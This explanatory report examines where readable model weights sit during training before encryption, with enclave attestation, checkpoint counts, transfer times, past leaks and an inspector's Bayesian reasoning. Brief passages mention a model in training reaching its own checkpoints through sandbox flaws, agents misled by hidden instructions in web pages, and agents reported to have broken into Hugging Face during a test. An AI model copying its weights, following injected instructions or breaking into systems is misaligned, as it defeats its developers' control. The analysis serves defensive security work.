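# Readable model weights during training, before encryption begins

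## Model weights, encryption and the period before encryption starts

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. The largest language models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so developers, security researchers and governments have looked for ways to control who can copy them. Some proposals would encrypt the weights and let only approved chips decrypt them. Most of these proposals apply only once the model is finished. Until then, the weights are stored in readable form on the machines where the developer trains and tests the model, often for months, and anyone with enough access can copy them.

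### Weights and checkpoints

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, and each layer turns one list into another. The simplest layer takes a list *x* and computes *Wx* + *b*, where *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a list of numbers called biases. Programmers choose the architecture, which is the order and layout of these operations, before training. Training then sets the values of *W* and *b*. The US research organisation RAND (2024) counts both as "weights" in its study of how to protect them.

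RAND concentrates on the weights because they hold the result of nearly everything expensive about a model. A rival would need training data, algorithmic know-how and a great deal of computing power to reproduce them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals a copy needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

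Weights are also stored as files, which makes them easier to secure than most trade secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with design know-how, which nobody can isolate as a single digital object because it is spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from which training can resume. Large training runs use thousands of chips, some of which fail, so the training program saves its state at intervals. Besides the weights, a checkpoint usually holds data from the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight at each step. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent error signals and one of their squares. The checkpoint may also record the step number and the position in the training data. A thief needs only the weights to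 run the model, but could use the optimizer's data to continue training from where the developer stopped.

### Encryption in storage, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data: at rest, in motion and in use. These standard terms appear in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Encryption at rest scrambles a file on a disk, and encryption in motion, or in transit, scrambles it while it crosses a network. Both are routine. RAND sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attacker they should stop. SL1 already includes at least 128-bit encryption for stored weights and for weights that cross an untrusted network. SL2 raises the figure for storage to 256 bits and puts the keys in a dedicated key management system.

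Data in use is harder, and the arithmetic of training shows why. In each step the program runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error of the predictions, and works out for every weight *w* a gradient *g*, which gives the direction and rate at which the error changes with that weight. Then it updates the weight:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* · *g*

Here *η* is the learning rate. With a weight of 0.500, a gradient of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0.498. An ordinary cipher turns 0.500 into a string of bits with no numerical relation to it. If the program subtracted 0.002 from that string and then decrypted the result, it would get a meaningless value. So the processor has to decrypt the weight before updating it, and a training run repeats this calculation for every weight at every step.

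Homomorphic encryption would avoid this, since it permits arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes it as too immature for the scale and speed that inference (running a finished model) requires. Training does the same computation as inference, then also computes gradients and updates the weights, so homomorphic encryption is very unlikely to be more practical for training.

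An encrypted disk protects a checkpoint only while it is stored there. When training resumes, the machine decrypts the file and loads the weights into memory, where whoever controls the machine's operating system can read them.

### Enclaves, attestation and key release

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a region of a processor whose memory the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. The program inside still works with readable numbers, so the arithmetic above is unchanged. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an encryption engine encrypts data before it enters memory and decrypts it only when the computation needs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the hardware disables debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces, which would otherwise let an observer follow the program. Current server processors from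 Intel and AMD can place a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical one with others) inside an enclave.

Isolation is of little use to an owner of weights who cannot tell a real enclave from an imitation. Attestation deals with this. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code that it loads, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a secret key that only genuine hardware holds. For a processor (CPU) enclave, the full sequence up to the release of a decryption key runs roughly like this:

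1. The owner encrypts the weights and deposits the decryption key on a key server, along with a policy that lists the fingerprints of approved software.
2. The operator of the machine starts the enclave, and the hardware takes fingerprints of the boot process, the operating system inside the enclave and the program.
3. The hardware signs these fingerprints. That signed statement is the attestation. In the version that the AI company Cohere uses, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains, it also covers an encryption key belonging to the enclave, so that nobody can pass off a genuine attestation as coming from a different machine.
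4. A verification service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the policy.
5. If they match, the key server sends the decryption key to the enclave in a form that only the enclave can open.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* summarizes this as evidence, validation and release. In one variant, the enclave generates the key itself instead of using a deposited one.

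A language model does most of its arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices, so the protection has to extend to them. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how this works on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 and the B200:

1. The operator switches the GPU to its confidential mode and restarts it. The GPU loads only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature, and it closes its protected memory to the rest of the machine.
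2. The driver software in the CPU enclave and the GPU agree on a shared session key. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method for deriving a common secret over a line that others can watch.
3. The GPU supplies its own signed attestation, and a verifier checks its identity, its firmware and its settings. Computing programs can run on the GPU only after this check succeeds.
4. Once the key server has released the key for the weights, the CPU enclave decrypts them, encrypts them again with the session key and places them in a stretch of ordinary shared memory, the "bounce buffer". The GPU fetches them from there and decrypts them in its protected memory.
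5. At the end of the job the GPU clears its state before the operator shuts the enclave down.

Blackwell GPUs with a suitable CPU can encrypt the connection directly and skip the bounce buffer, which is faster.

These guarantees do not cover all physical attacks or flaws in the program running inside the enclave. Nertney and Mandakolathur put sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. RAND, which calls for enclaves at SL4 and above, wants protection against physical attacks and noted in 2024 that GPU enclaves did not provide it. An attestation identifies the code in the enclave but does not show whether that code is safe. A program that wrote the weights to an ordinary disk would still produce a valid attestation. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* therefore lists application flaws among the things its design does not cover.

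RAND proposes that enclaves admit only audited code that outputs nothing but the model's responses. This rule suits inference, but a training program must output weights to save checkpoints. For training, the rule would have to require that every checkpoint be encrypted before it leaves the enclave. Confidential training is training under this condition, with weights readable only inside enclaves.

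### The hardware lock and the window before it

A hardware lock keeps the weights encrypted in storage and allows only approved hardware to decrypt them. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a version in which the model's provider sends encrypted files to another organisation's data centre, and the key is sent only after attestation. The data centre's operator can start and stop the service but cannot read the model.

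Developers encrypt a model's weights late in its development. The stages below overlap in practice, and developers often test a model while still training it.

| Stage | What happens | State of the weights if the developer adds a lock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The weights start as random numbers and the model learns from a very large body of text | Readable in GPU memory and in checkpoints |
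| Post-training | The developer adjusts the model with examples and feedback | Readable, in several versions |
| Evaluation | Staff, and sometimes outsiders, test abilities and risks | Readable on the test machines |
| Packaging | The developer picks a version, prepares it for use and encrypts it | Readable at the start, encrypted at the end |
| Deployment | Approved machines run the model | The locked copy is readable only inside enclaves |

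The pre-encryption window runs from the first training step until the weights are encrypted and no readable copy should remain. The value of a readable copy depends on when it was made. A copy from the first hour of pretraining is close to random noise, but one from the last weeks of post-training may be nearly as good as the finished product.

The weights also stay readable until someone finds and deletes the unencrypted copies, because encrypting a file creates a second file and leaves the first in place. The encrypted file is no evidence that anyone has done this. RAND warns that a thief can take the weights from a less secure extra copy even when the main system is well protected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the same point about insecure backups.

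For models dangerous enough to need SL4 or above, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that an owner may instead want to keep the weights confidential from the start of pretraining, so that even the owner has no direct access to them. However, their design does not cover training, and they do not work out how to do this.

### Readable to whom?

Disk encryption keeps a burglar from reading the weights, but not an engineer who can log in and open the file. Whether a measure protects the weights depends on who it has to stop, and four parties matter here.

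Encryption in storage and in transit works well against an outside thief who steals a drive, finds a forgotten backup or taps a network line, as long as he does not also get the key. It works much less well if he takes over an employee's account on a running system, because the system will then decrypt files for him as it would for the employee.

The cloud operator owns the machines the developer trains on. If the developer keeps the keys, disk encryption stops the operator's staff from reading stored files or discarded drives, but not from reading the memory of a running machine. Commercial enclaves exist largely to protect that memory.

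An insider has legitimate access, so the disk decrypts for them during normal work. RAND does not expect SL2 to withstand insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, RAND replaces direct read access with restricted software interfaces, even for authorised staff, because direct access makes copying trivial. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) need full access to the weights, so this restriction significantly changes how researchers work.

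The last party is the developer, when it is bound by an agreement. Suppose a company, or a state with its own AI programme, has promised to keep a model on approved hardware only, and the other side worries that it will keep a copy elsewhere. Disk encryption does not prevent this because the developer holds the key, so for the purposes of the agreement, the weights on its encrypted disks are readable.

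An enclave changes that only if the developer cannot decide alone which code the key server approves. A developer that controls the list can add a program that copies the weights out, and the attestation will still correctly show that approved code is running. Commercial designs do not try to prevent this, because they address a different conflict. NVIDIA's zero-trust architecture has three parties who distrust one another: the model's owner, the infrastructure operator and the customer who supplies the data. The customer worries that the owner might misuse or leak that data. The design protects the weights on the owner's behalf, and none of the three parties needs protection from a copy that the owner keeps.

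## Where readable copies sit during a large training run

Companies that keep their models secret publish little about how they store weights during training. Better accounts come from groups that release their models and from firms that operate training clusters. In late 2025 the Korean company Upstage trained Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters (individual weights and biases), on 60 servers with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each. Lablup, whose software schedules jobs on those servers, published 55 days of measurements in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Lablup was studying hardware failures and slow storage rather than theft, but its figures are detailed enough to trace the weights from GPU to disk and count the copies.

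### From GPU memory to shared storage

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Solar Open take up 204 GB. A B200 GPU has 192 GB of memory, and training also needs room for gradients and optimizer data. Upstage therefore split the model across the 80 GPUs of ten servers. The 60 servers formed six such groups, each holding all the weights and training on different text. GPU memory thus contained six complete readable copies at any moment, each in 80 pieces. Upstage divided the servers into groups for speed, which helped recover a 22% drop in measured throughput that came with going from 16 servers to 60.

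Other layouts produce fewer copies. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), from a university group in Abu Dhabi, describes six openly released models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. (They are unrelated to Kimi K2, a Chinese model discussed below.) During pretraining, the K2 Team spread its largest model over all the GPUs in the job, so GPU memory held one copy. Later, the team trained the model on much longer texts and divided each text among several GPUs, which need the same weights. GPU memory held four copies in those stages.

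Saving a checkpoint creates further copies outside the GPUs. In the Solar Open run, each save went as follows:

1. The GPUs stopped computing for a moment, usually about 18 seconds.
2. The servers copied weights and optimizer data from GPU memory into a staging buffer in their ordinary main memory.
3. The operating system sent the contents of the buffer over a separate network to a shared storage system with a capacity of about 2,250 TB.

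This path skips the servers' own disks, but some training systems write to a local disk first, which adds a copy that survives a power loss.

One checkpoint was 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. That is about the size of one set of weights with its optimizer data, so the program saved only one of the six copies.

The training program reserves the staging buffer in each server's main memory once and reuses it at every save, so each server's part of the last checkpoint presumably stays there until the next save overwrites it two hours later. Restarts also leave data in main memory, because each server reads about 200 GB of checkpoint and training data into the operating system's file cache when a job starts. Lablup found signs that new jobs sometimes read data that an earlier job had left in this cache, so ending a training job does not by itself clear the weights from the machines.

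Over the 55 days, the program saved 523 checkpoints, totaling about 680 TB. Shared storage use grew by about 510 TB in the same period, from 450 to 963 TB. Lablup calls accumulated checkpoints the main cause of this growth but does not give their share. If checkpoints accounted for between half and all of the growth, roughly 200 to 390 of them remained at the end.

### Why developers keep so many checkpoints

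The first reason is that hardware fails, and one faulty GPU can stop the whole run because all the GPUs in a job exchange results in every training step. Lablup cites Meta's figures for Llama 3, a 405-billion-parameter model described in 2024. Its pretraining was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about once every three hours. The Solar Open run used 480 GPUs and stopped about once every 56 hours. After each failure, the program had to load the latest checkpoint and repeat everything since, which took about an hour on average.

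The Young/Daly model, a standard formula, gives the best interval between saves. If a save takes *δ* seconds and the program saves every *T* seconds, saving uses up a fraction *δ*/*T* of the time. If a failure occurs every *M* seconds on average and destroys half an interval of work, failures use up *T*/(2*M*). The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*δM*)

For most of the Solar Open run, *δ* was about 18 seconds and *M* about 56 hours, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. Upstage saved every 134 minutes, and every 82 minutes in the final phase. By the formula, it lost 2.2% of its training time at the 134-minute interval, against about 1.3% at the best interval.

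Bigger clusters fail more often, so a developer that follows the formula will write readable copies more often as its clusters grow. With Meta's failure rate and a save of 18 seconds, the formula gives an interval of under 11 minutes. Lablup also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 30 minutes, in which case the best interval would be around four minutes.

Recovery from a crash requires only the newest checkpoint, however, so the program could delete the rest. The K2 Team reports saving its largest model about every 250 steps and deleting older checkpoints over time, but it kept some, usually one every 5,000 steps, for evaluation. A scheduled job also copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's S3 cloud storage in case the cluster's own file system was lost.

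Older checkpoints matter when training goes wrong without any hardware failure. Sometimes the loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce, jumps suddenly. When this happened, the K2 Team usually restarted from the latest checkpoint. In 40 cases during pretraining it went back further, once by 4,217 steps, or about 17 checkpoints.

One of these episodes began near step 199,555, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Training resumed from step 199,500, but the loss jumped again at nearly the same place, as it did in several more attempts. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the next attempt got past that point. About a thousand steps later the problem returned, and the system restarted more than forty times from a single checkpoint, at step 200,500, before another rollback solved it. Nobody could have known in advance that the checkpoint from step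 196,000 would be needed, which is a good reason to keep many older checkpoints.

The K2 Team also combined checkpoints. It ended pretraining without lowering the learning rate, so the weights were still changing a good deal from step to step. To smooth out these changes, it averaged four checkpoints spaced 1,500 steps apart and continued from the average.

The K2 Team's run also shows that the optimizer's data matters little to someone who has the weights. Partway through pretraining, the team changed the training data, discarded the optimizer's data and continued from the weights alone. It raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps and then trained for another 239,000. A thief with a copy of the weights and enough computing power could do the same.

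### The arithmetic for one trillion parameters

The largest models today have a trillion parameters or more. The storage one copy needs depends on what the copy is for, since training keeps each weight in more than one form.

GPUs calculate fastest with short numbers, so most of the work uses 16-bit weights of two bytes each. These are too coarse for training's small updates. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the nearest number below 0.5 is about 0.498. If an update subtracted 0.0001 from a weight of 0.5, the result would round back to 0.5, leaving the weight unchanged. Training programs therefore apply the updates to a 32-bit master copy and derive the 16-bit working copy from it. Adam's two running averages also take 32 bits each.

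| Data | Bytes per parameter | Size for one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit working copy of the weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of the gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total in memory | 14 | 14 TB |

A checkpoint can leave out the working copy, because the program can recreate it by rounding the master copy. This reduces the checkpoint to 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), on the training software for the open Olmo models, lists the same checkpoint contents. Its example model has 166.7 billion parameters and a checkpoint of 1,863 GiB (about 2 TB). Lablup's figures for Solar Open imply a similar size, 12.7 bytes per parameter.

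Olmo-core checkpoints can also be loaded on a cluster with a different number or arrangement of GPUs. Developers want this because they often change the layout between stages of training, but it means a stolen checkpoint can be loaded on a cluster unlike the one that produced it.

A thief who wants to run the model can cut the 12 TB to 2 TB by dropping Adam's averages and rounding the master copy to lower precision.

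Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model on the K2 Team's schedule, which had 450,000 pretraining steps and another 57,000 in the long-text stages that followed. Saving a checkpoint every 250 steps would produce about 2,030 checkpoints and 24,000 TB of data, not counting the steps the team had to repeat. If the developer keeps one checkpoint every 5,000 steps, about 100 remain, totaling 1,200 TB. It would also need to keep roughly the latest 17 to be able to go back as far as the K2 Team once did. If it copies only the 100 long-term checkpoints to a cloud service, it will have about 220 complete sets of weights in files before post-training begins.

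Around ten of the long-term checkpoints come from the last tenth of the run, when a copy is worth most, and each has a duplicate in the cloud. Any of these roughly 20 files would give a thief most of what the developer paid for in pretraining.

### Reinforcement learning sends the weights to more machines

Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many problems, a program scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Writing answers takes more computing power than adjusting the weights, and developers usually assign the two jobs to different machines. After each adjustment, the machines that write answers need the new weights.

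Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe such a run at their company, Prime Intellect, in *INTELLECT-3*. The company started from an open model with 106 billion parameters and used 60 servers, each with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Sixteen servers adjusted the weights and 44 generated answers. The engineers first tried linking the answering servers into one large system, but the speed stopped rising as they added machines. They then ran each answering server independently, so each needed its own complete copy of the model.

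A training step took about 25 minutes. As soon as new weights were ready, the answering servers paused, loaded them and continued, sometimes in the middle of an answer. At two bytes per parameter the model is 212 GB, so each update delivered about 9.3 TB to the 44 servers. In a day of uninterrupted training they would receive more than 2,500 complete copies. Each copy replaces the previous one in memory, so the number at any moment stays at 44. Someone could still take the current weights from any of those 44 machines, and by this stage the model is nearly finished.

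During reinforcement learning of an earlier model, INTELLECT-2 (2025), Prime Intellect sent the updated weights to volunteers' machines, which generated the answers. The volunteers controlled these machines, so each of them could have saved the model at any stage of this training. That was acceptable because Prime Intellect published the model anyway. A developer with a secret model could not use volunteers this way unless their machines had enclaves.

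Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, has published *Checkpoint Engine*, the software it uses to send updated weights to its answering servers. Moonshot says the software can update Kimi K2 across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds. It normally broadcasts the weights to all the servers at once, but its documentation also describes a second method for servers that join during the run, for instance after a restart. The set of machines with a copy can therefore change from hour to hour, and a developer that wanted a list of them would have to update it automatically.

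vLLM (2026), an open-source project that makes software for running language models, reports a faster transfer on a smaller system. It sent Kimi K2 in 16-bit form from 32 training servers to 16 answering servers in 7.53 seconds. These speeds apply to the fast networks inside a cluster, and taking a copy out of the building is slower. They do show that a machine inside the cluster, once an attacker controls it, could obtain a full set of weights in well under a minute.

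The copies on the answering servers can also be much smaller than those from pretraining. Applied Compute has trained Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, with reinforcement learning and stores the weights on its answering servers in a 4-bit format. The 4-bit version fits on one server with B300 GPUs and runs well on two, whereas the 16-bit version would need four. A trillion parameters at four bits each take up about 0.5 TB. Applied Compute notes that commercial services also tend to run compressed models, so a thief who took the 4-bit copy would have something close to what paying customers use, at a quarter of the size of the 16-bit version.

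Post-training can also produce several full-sized models. The K2 Team trained five separate versions of its largest model from the same checkpoint, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then merged their weights into one model, which took a few minutes, and trained that model further on examples. Each of the five versions has its own checkpoints and its own servers to generate its answers. A developer that later encrypted the merged model would also have to find and delete every copy of the five versions.

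### Copies for evaluation

Developers test a model throughout its training, and some tests require no new copy of its weights. Senghaas and colleagues mixed test questions in with the training problems and sent both to the same 44 servers, so the results arrived while training continued.

Other tests require a readable copy of the weights. To compare an older checkpoint with the current model, developers must load the checkpoint on separate machines, usually after removing the optimizer's data and converting the file to a format the testing software accepts. The K2 Team tested its models this way after each stage of training on long texts. It also released compressed 8-bit and 4-bit versions of its largest model. Compression can change a model's behaviour, so a careful developer will test the compressed versions too, and each version is another readable file.

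Testers outside the company usually get access to the model but not its files. McCann-Sayles and Verma of Tinfoil, a company that sells computing in enclaves, describe the usual arrangements in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026). Anyone can send questions to a commercial model over the internet. Developers sometimes give more access to organisations they trust, such as METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the US and British government institutes for AI testing, CAISI and UK AISI. This may include a version without the filters that block dangerous requests, or the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Developers heavily restrict access to the model's internal calculations and weights, mainly because they fear a leak.

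This limits the number of copies, but some problems are hard to find from the outside. To address this, McCann-Sayles and Verma propose running an audit inside an enclave. The developer supplies the encrypted weights, and the auditor supplies the test questions and the code. Both agree on the program beforehand, and attestation lets each check that the enclave is running it. The auditor receives the results but never the weights, and the developer does not see the questions.

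The detailed design, from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, allows the auditor to record the model's activations (the intermediate numbers each layer produces) and alter them to see how the answers change. It also limits and monitors the data that leave the enclave. This is essential because an auditor who could take out unlimited activations and gradients might be able to use them to reconstruct parts of the model.

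Pour Demain tested the idea on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight H200 GPUs. With software that records activations, the model ran 33% slower in confidential mode than in normal mode. Without this software, the difference was under 7%. Most of the slowdown came from sending instructions to the GPU one at a time, not from the recording itself. Normally the GPU stores the hundreds of instructions needed to produce one word and replays them after a single command from the processor. The recording software has to interrupt after each layer, so the processor must send each instruction separately, and in confidential mode each one passes over an encrypted connection. The slowdown was also 33% when Pour Demain switched off the replay and ran the model without the recording software.

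A slowdown of a third seems acceptable for an audit, which runs for days rather than months. The test does not show whether developers would agree to such an audit, because the weights of GLM-5.1 are public and no secret was at stake. Tinfoil also sells the platform, so it has an interest in a favourable result. The design protects only the copy that the auditor uses, not the developer's checkpoints, training servers or test machines.

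### Who can reach the copies

Research staff need to start training jobs, examine checkpoints and compare versions, and the simplest way to let them is to give their accounts permission to read the files. Large clusters are also built for convenience. On Prime Intellect's cluster, users could log in from one server to any other without entering a password or key each time. This helps an engineer who has to inspect 64 machines, but an intruder who took over that engineer's account could reach the other servers just as easily.

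The people who run the machines may also have access to readable copies. Five organisations operated the cluster on which Upstage trained Solar Open: SK Telecom ran the cloud service, Upstage developed the model, Lablup managed the jobs, NVIDIA looked after the hardware and VAST Data looked after the storage. Lablup writes that they shared monitoring data, which is not the same as access to the weights. But unless Upstage encrypted its checkpoints with its own key, employees of several companies may have been able to copy them. The K2 Team's cluster also served other projects, and its backups were on Amazon's machines, so it also matters whether the team encrypted its checkpoints with its own key.

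Programs also need access, which makes it hard for a human to control every use of the weights. When a Solar Open job failed, the scheduling software could restart it about ten minutes later, even at night. The K2 Team had a program that checked the loss every 30 minutes and loaded an earlier checkpoint if the loss had jumped. Requiring two people to approve each decryption would work for a finished model that a company installs once a month, but during a training run it would leave thousands of GPUs idle while the job waited for approval. In practice, the developer has to give the keys to automatic systems, and an attacker who controls one of these systems can use its keys.

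The model in training might also gain access to its own weights. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the model writes code that the developer runs to test. Senghaas and colleagues ran such code in more than 4,000 sandboxes at once. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to prevent a program from reaching the rest of the system. They treated all of the code as untrusted, placed an extra software layer between it and the host machine, and could limit its network connections. If a sandbox had a flaw and a network route to the training cluster, the model's code could reach the checkpoints.

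Laboratories now use AI agents to write training code, start experiments and analyse the results. An agent that works under a researcher's account can open any file the researcher can, including checkpoints, unless the laboratory gives it narrower permissions. Narrow permissions are awkward for some tasks. For example, an agent that has to find out why a checkpoint fails to load will need to read at least part of it. An outsider may be able to misuse such an agent without stealing a password, since instructions hidden in a web page or a code library can sometimes lead it to do things its user never asked for. RAND's SL3 rule against direct read access would have to apply to agents as strictly as to staff.

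## The Miqu leak and what later encryption can show about earlier copies

Most of the copies described so far stay on machines that the developer or its suppliers run. Developers also give copies to outsiders, and the two best-known leaks of language model weights began with such copies.

### Two leaks after distribution

On or about 28 January 2024, the user "Miqu Dev" uploaded the language model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. VentureBeat reported that someone posted a link on the message board 4chan the same day. Users found that the model came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. It also used the same prompt format as the French company Mistral's models, and some guessed that the name meant "Mistral quantized". Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which shrinks the file but loses some precision.

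Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the origin a few days later, writing on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise its copy. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to offer a model to a few selected customers, and finished pretraining on the day it released Mistral 7B, in September 2023. The model was about four months old when it leaked, but The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most early user tests.

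The upload, *miqu-1-70b* by miqudev, contains three files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. Seventy billion parameters at 16 bits each would take 140 GB, so even the largest file has only about 5.6 bits per weight. The model was still useful at that precision, and one user in Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution* thread described running it on a rented server for $30 a month. Others had already converted the files back to 16 bits, which is a convenient format for further training but does not restore the lost precision.

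Mensch's only request was a change to the model's description page, which gave the thread its name. He did not ask for the files to be removed, and they were still there about a year later. Removing them would have achieved little by then, since so many people had copies. A watermark can help an owner find out who leaked a file, but it cannot undo the leak.

Meta had lost control of the first LLaMA model in a similar way in 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, but about a week after the announcement, according to CyberScoop, a download link appeared on 4chan and spread quickly. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

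Both leaks happened after Mistral and Meta had chosen to hand over the files, and a recipient apparently passed them on. Neither involved a break-in at a training cluster, so neither is an example of theft during the pre-encryption window. If anything, they support using hardware locks on finished models. Mistral's customer could have run the model inside an enclave, and the customer's employee would then have had no readable file to upload.

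### Intrusions in 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have publicly reported a theft of weights from a training cluster as of October 2026. The closest older case may be Anlatan, which runs the writing and image service NovelAI. In a takedown notice to the code-hosting site GitHub, Anlatan complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code". Anlatan sold access to its model as a service, so the files probably came from its own systems, but the source could have been a code repository or a storage folder as easily as a training machine.

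More recent intruders have got hold of source code or gained the use of a model:

- In April 2026, members of an online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not open to the public. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed the model's location from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic told reporters that it had no indication of activity beyond the contractor's environment, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The group could send the model questions, but nobody has reported that it copied the weights.
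- Also in 2026, Anthropic leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The company said that the leak did not expose any weights, according to Futurism's *Rules For Thee*.
- In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP took 450 code repositories from Mistral, an incident that the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) records. The group claimed about five gigabytes of material and asked for no more than $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral said that the intruders had not reached its research and testing environments. Five gigabytes would in any case hold only a small model, with about ten billion parameters at four bits each.
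- In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron used Claude to break into OpenAI's community forum, and from there reached employees' ChatGPT accounts. The whole attack took less than three days, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported. Through one account they could read a large private code repository. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told reporters that they did not think it contained weights, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*.

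US officials have also accused Chinese companies of "stealing" American models by distillation, as Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* (2026) describes. Distillation trains a model on another model's answers, which can transfer some abilities but does not copy the weight file.

The lack of a reported theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A spy who obtained a checkpoint would have reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never notice. A developer that did notice might not have to tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call for stronger reporting rules after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible.

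### Two histories that look the same

Suppose a developer finishes a model, encrypts it, locks it to approved hardware, and then invites an inspector to check that no other copy exists. The model could have either of two otherwise identical histories. In the clean history, nobody ever copied the weights. In the copied history, someone at the company put the weights on a drive a week before the lock and stored the drive in a safe in another city.

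The inspector confirms that the file can be decrypted only in approved enclaves, that the attestations are valid, and that the key server has released keys only to approved programs. The inspector also searches the training cluster and finds no readable weights. These results are all equally likely whether or not someone copied the weights before encryption, because a copy on a drive in the safe affects none of them.

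Bayes' rule gives the effect on the inspector's beliefs. Write *E* for everything the inspector observes, *C* for the copied history and *N* for the clean one. Then

P(*C* | *E*) = P(*E* | *C*) · P(*C*) / [P(*E* | *C*) · P(*C*) + P(*E* | *N*) · P(*N*)]

Say the inspector thought at the outset that there was a 20% chance of a hidden copy. The inspection comes out well with probability 0.95 in either history, since even an honest developer will sometimes have a machine that fails a check. The result is

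0.95 · 0.20 / (0.95 · 0.20 + 0.95 · 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.95 = 0.20

The probability is still 20%. The 0.95 cancels, so inspecting the same lock more carefully or more often would not change the result. The update depends only on the ratio of P(*E* | *C*) to P(*E* | *N*). That ratio is one here, so any starting probability, whether 2% or 70%, would stay the same.

The argument leaves the inspector with the same reasons for trust or suspicion as before, so it does not show that a hidden copy is likely. Anyone who claims that the encryption has made a hidden copy less likely needs to name an observation that would have been different if a copy existed.

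### When the histories differ

Such observations can exist because the argument assumes that the copy left no trace and that nobody has used it since, and either assumption may be false. The examples below all start from a 20% chance that a copy was made. The probabilities are invented, but they show roughly how much different kinds of evidence can change an inspector's estimate.

| What the inspector learns | Chance of this if a copy exists | Chance of this if none exists | Chance of a copy afterwards |
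|---|---|---|---|
| The lock works | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| Network logs held by an outside party show no unexplained transfer | 40% | 100% | 9% |
| Network logs that the developer could have edited show no unexplained transfer | 90% | 100% | 18% |
| Nobody has seen the copy in use for three years | 73% | 100% | 15% |
| The developer agreed to the lock | 90% | 60% | 27% |

Logs help most when someone outside the developer's control kept them and when copying was hard to do unnoticed. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s) can take as little as 1,600 seconds, about 27 minutes.

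| Copy of a model with one trillion parameters | Size | At 1 Gb/s | At 10 Gb/s | At 100 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 67 minutes | 7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Checkpoint with optimizer data | 12 TB | 27 hours | 2.7 hours | 16 minutes |

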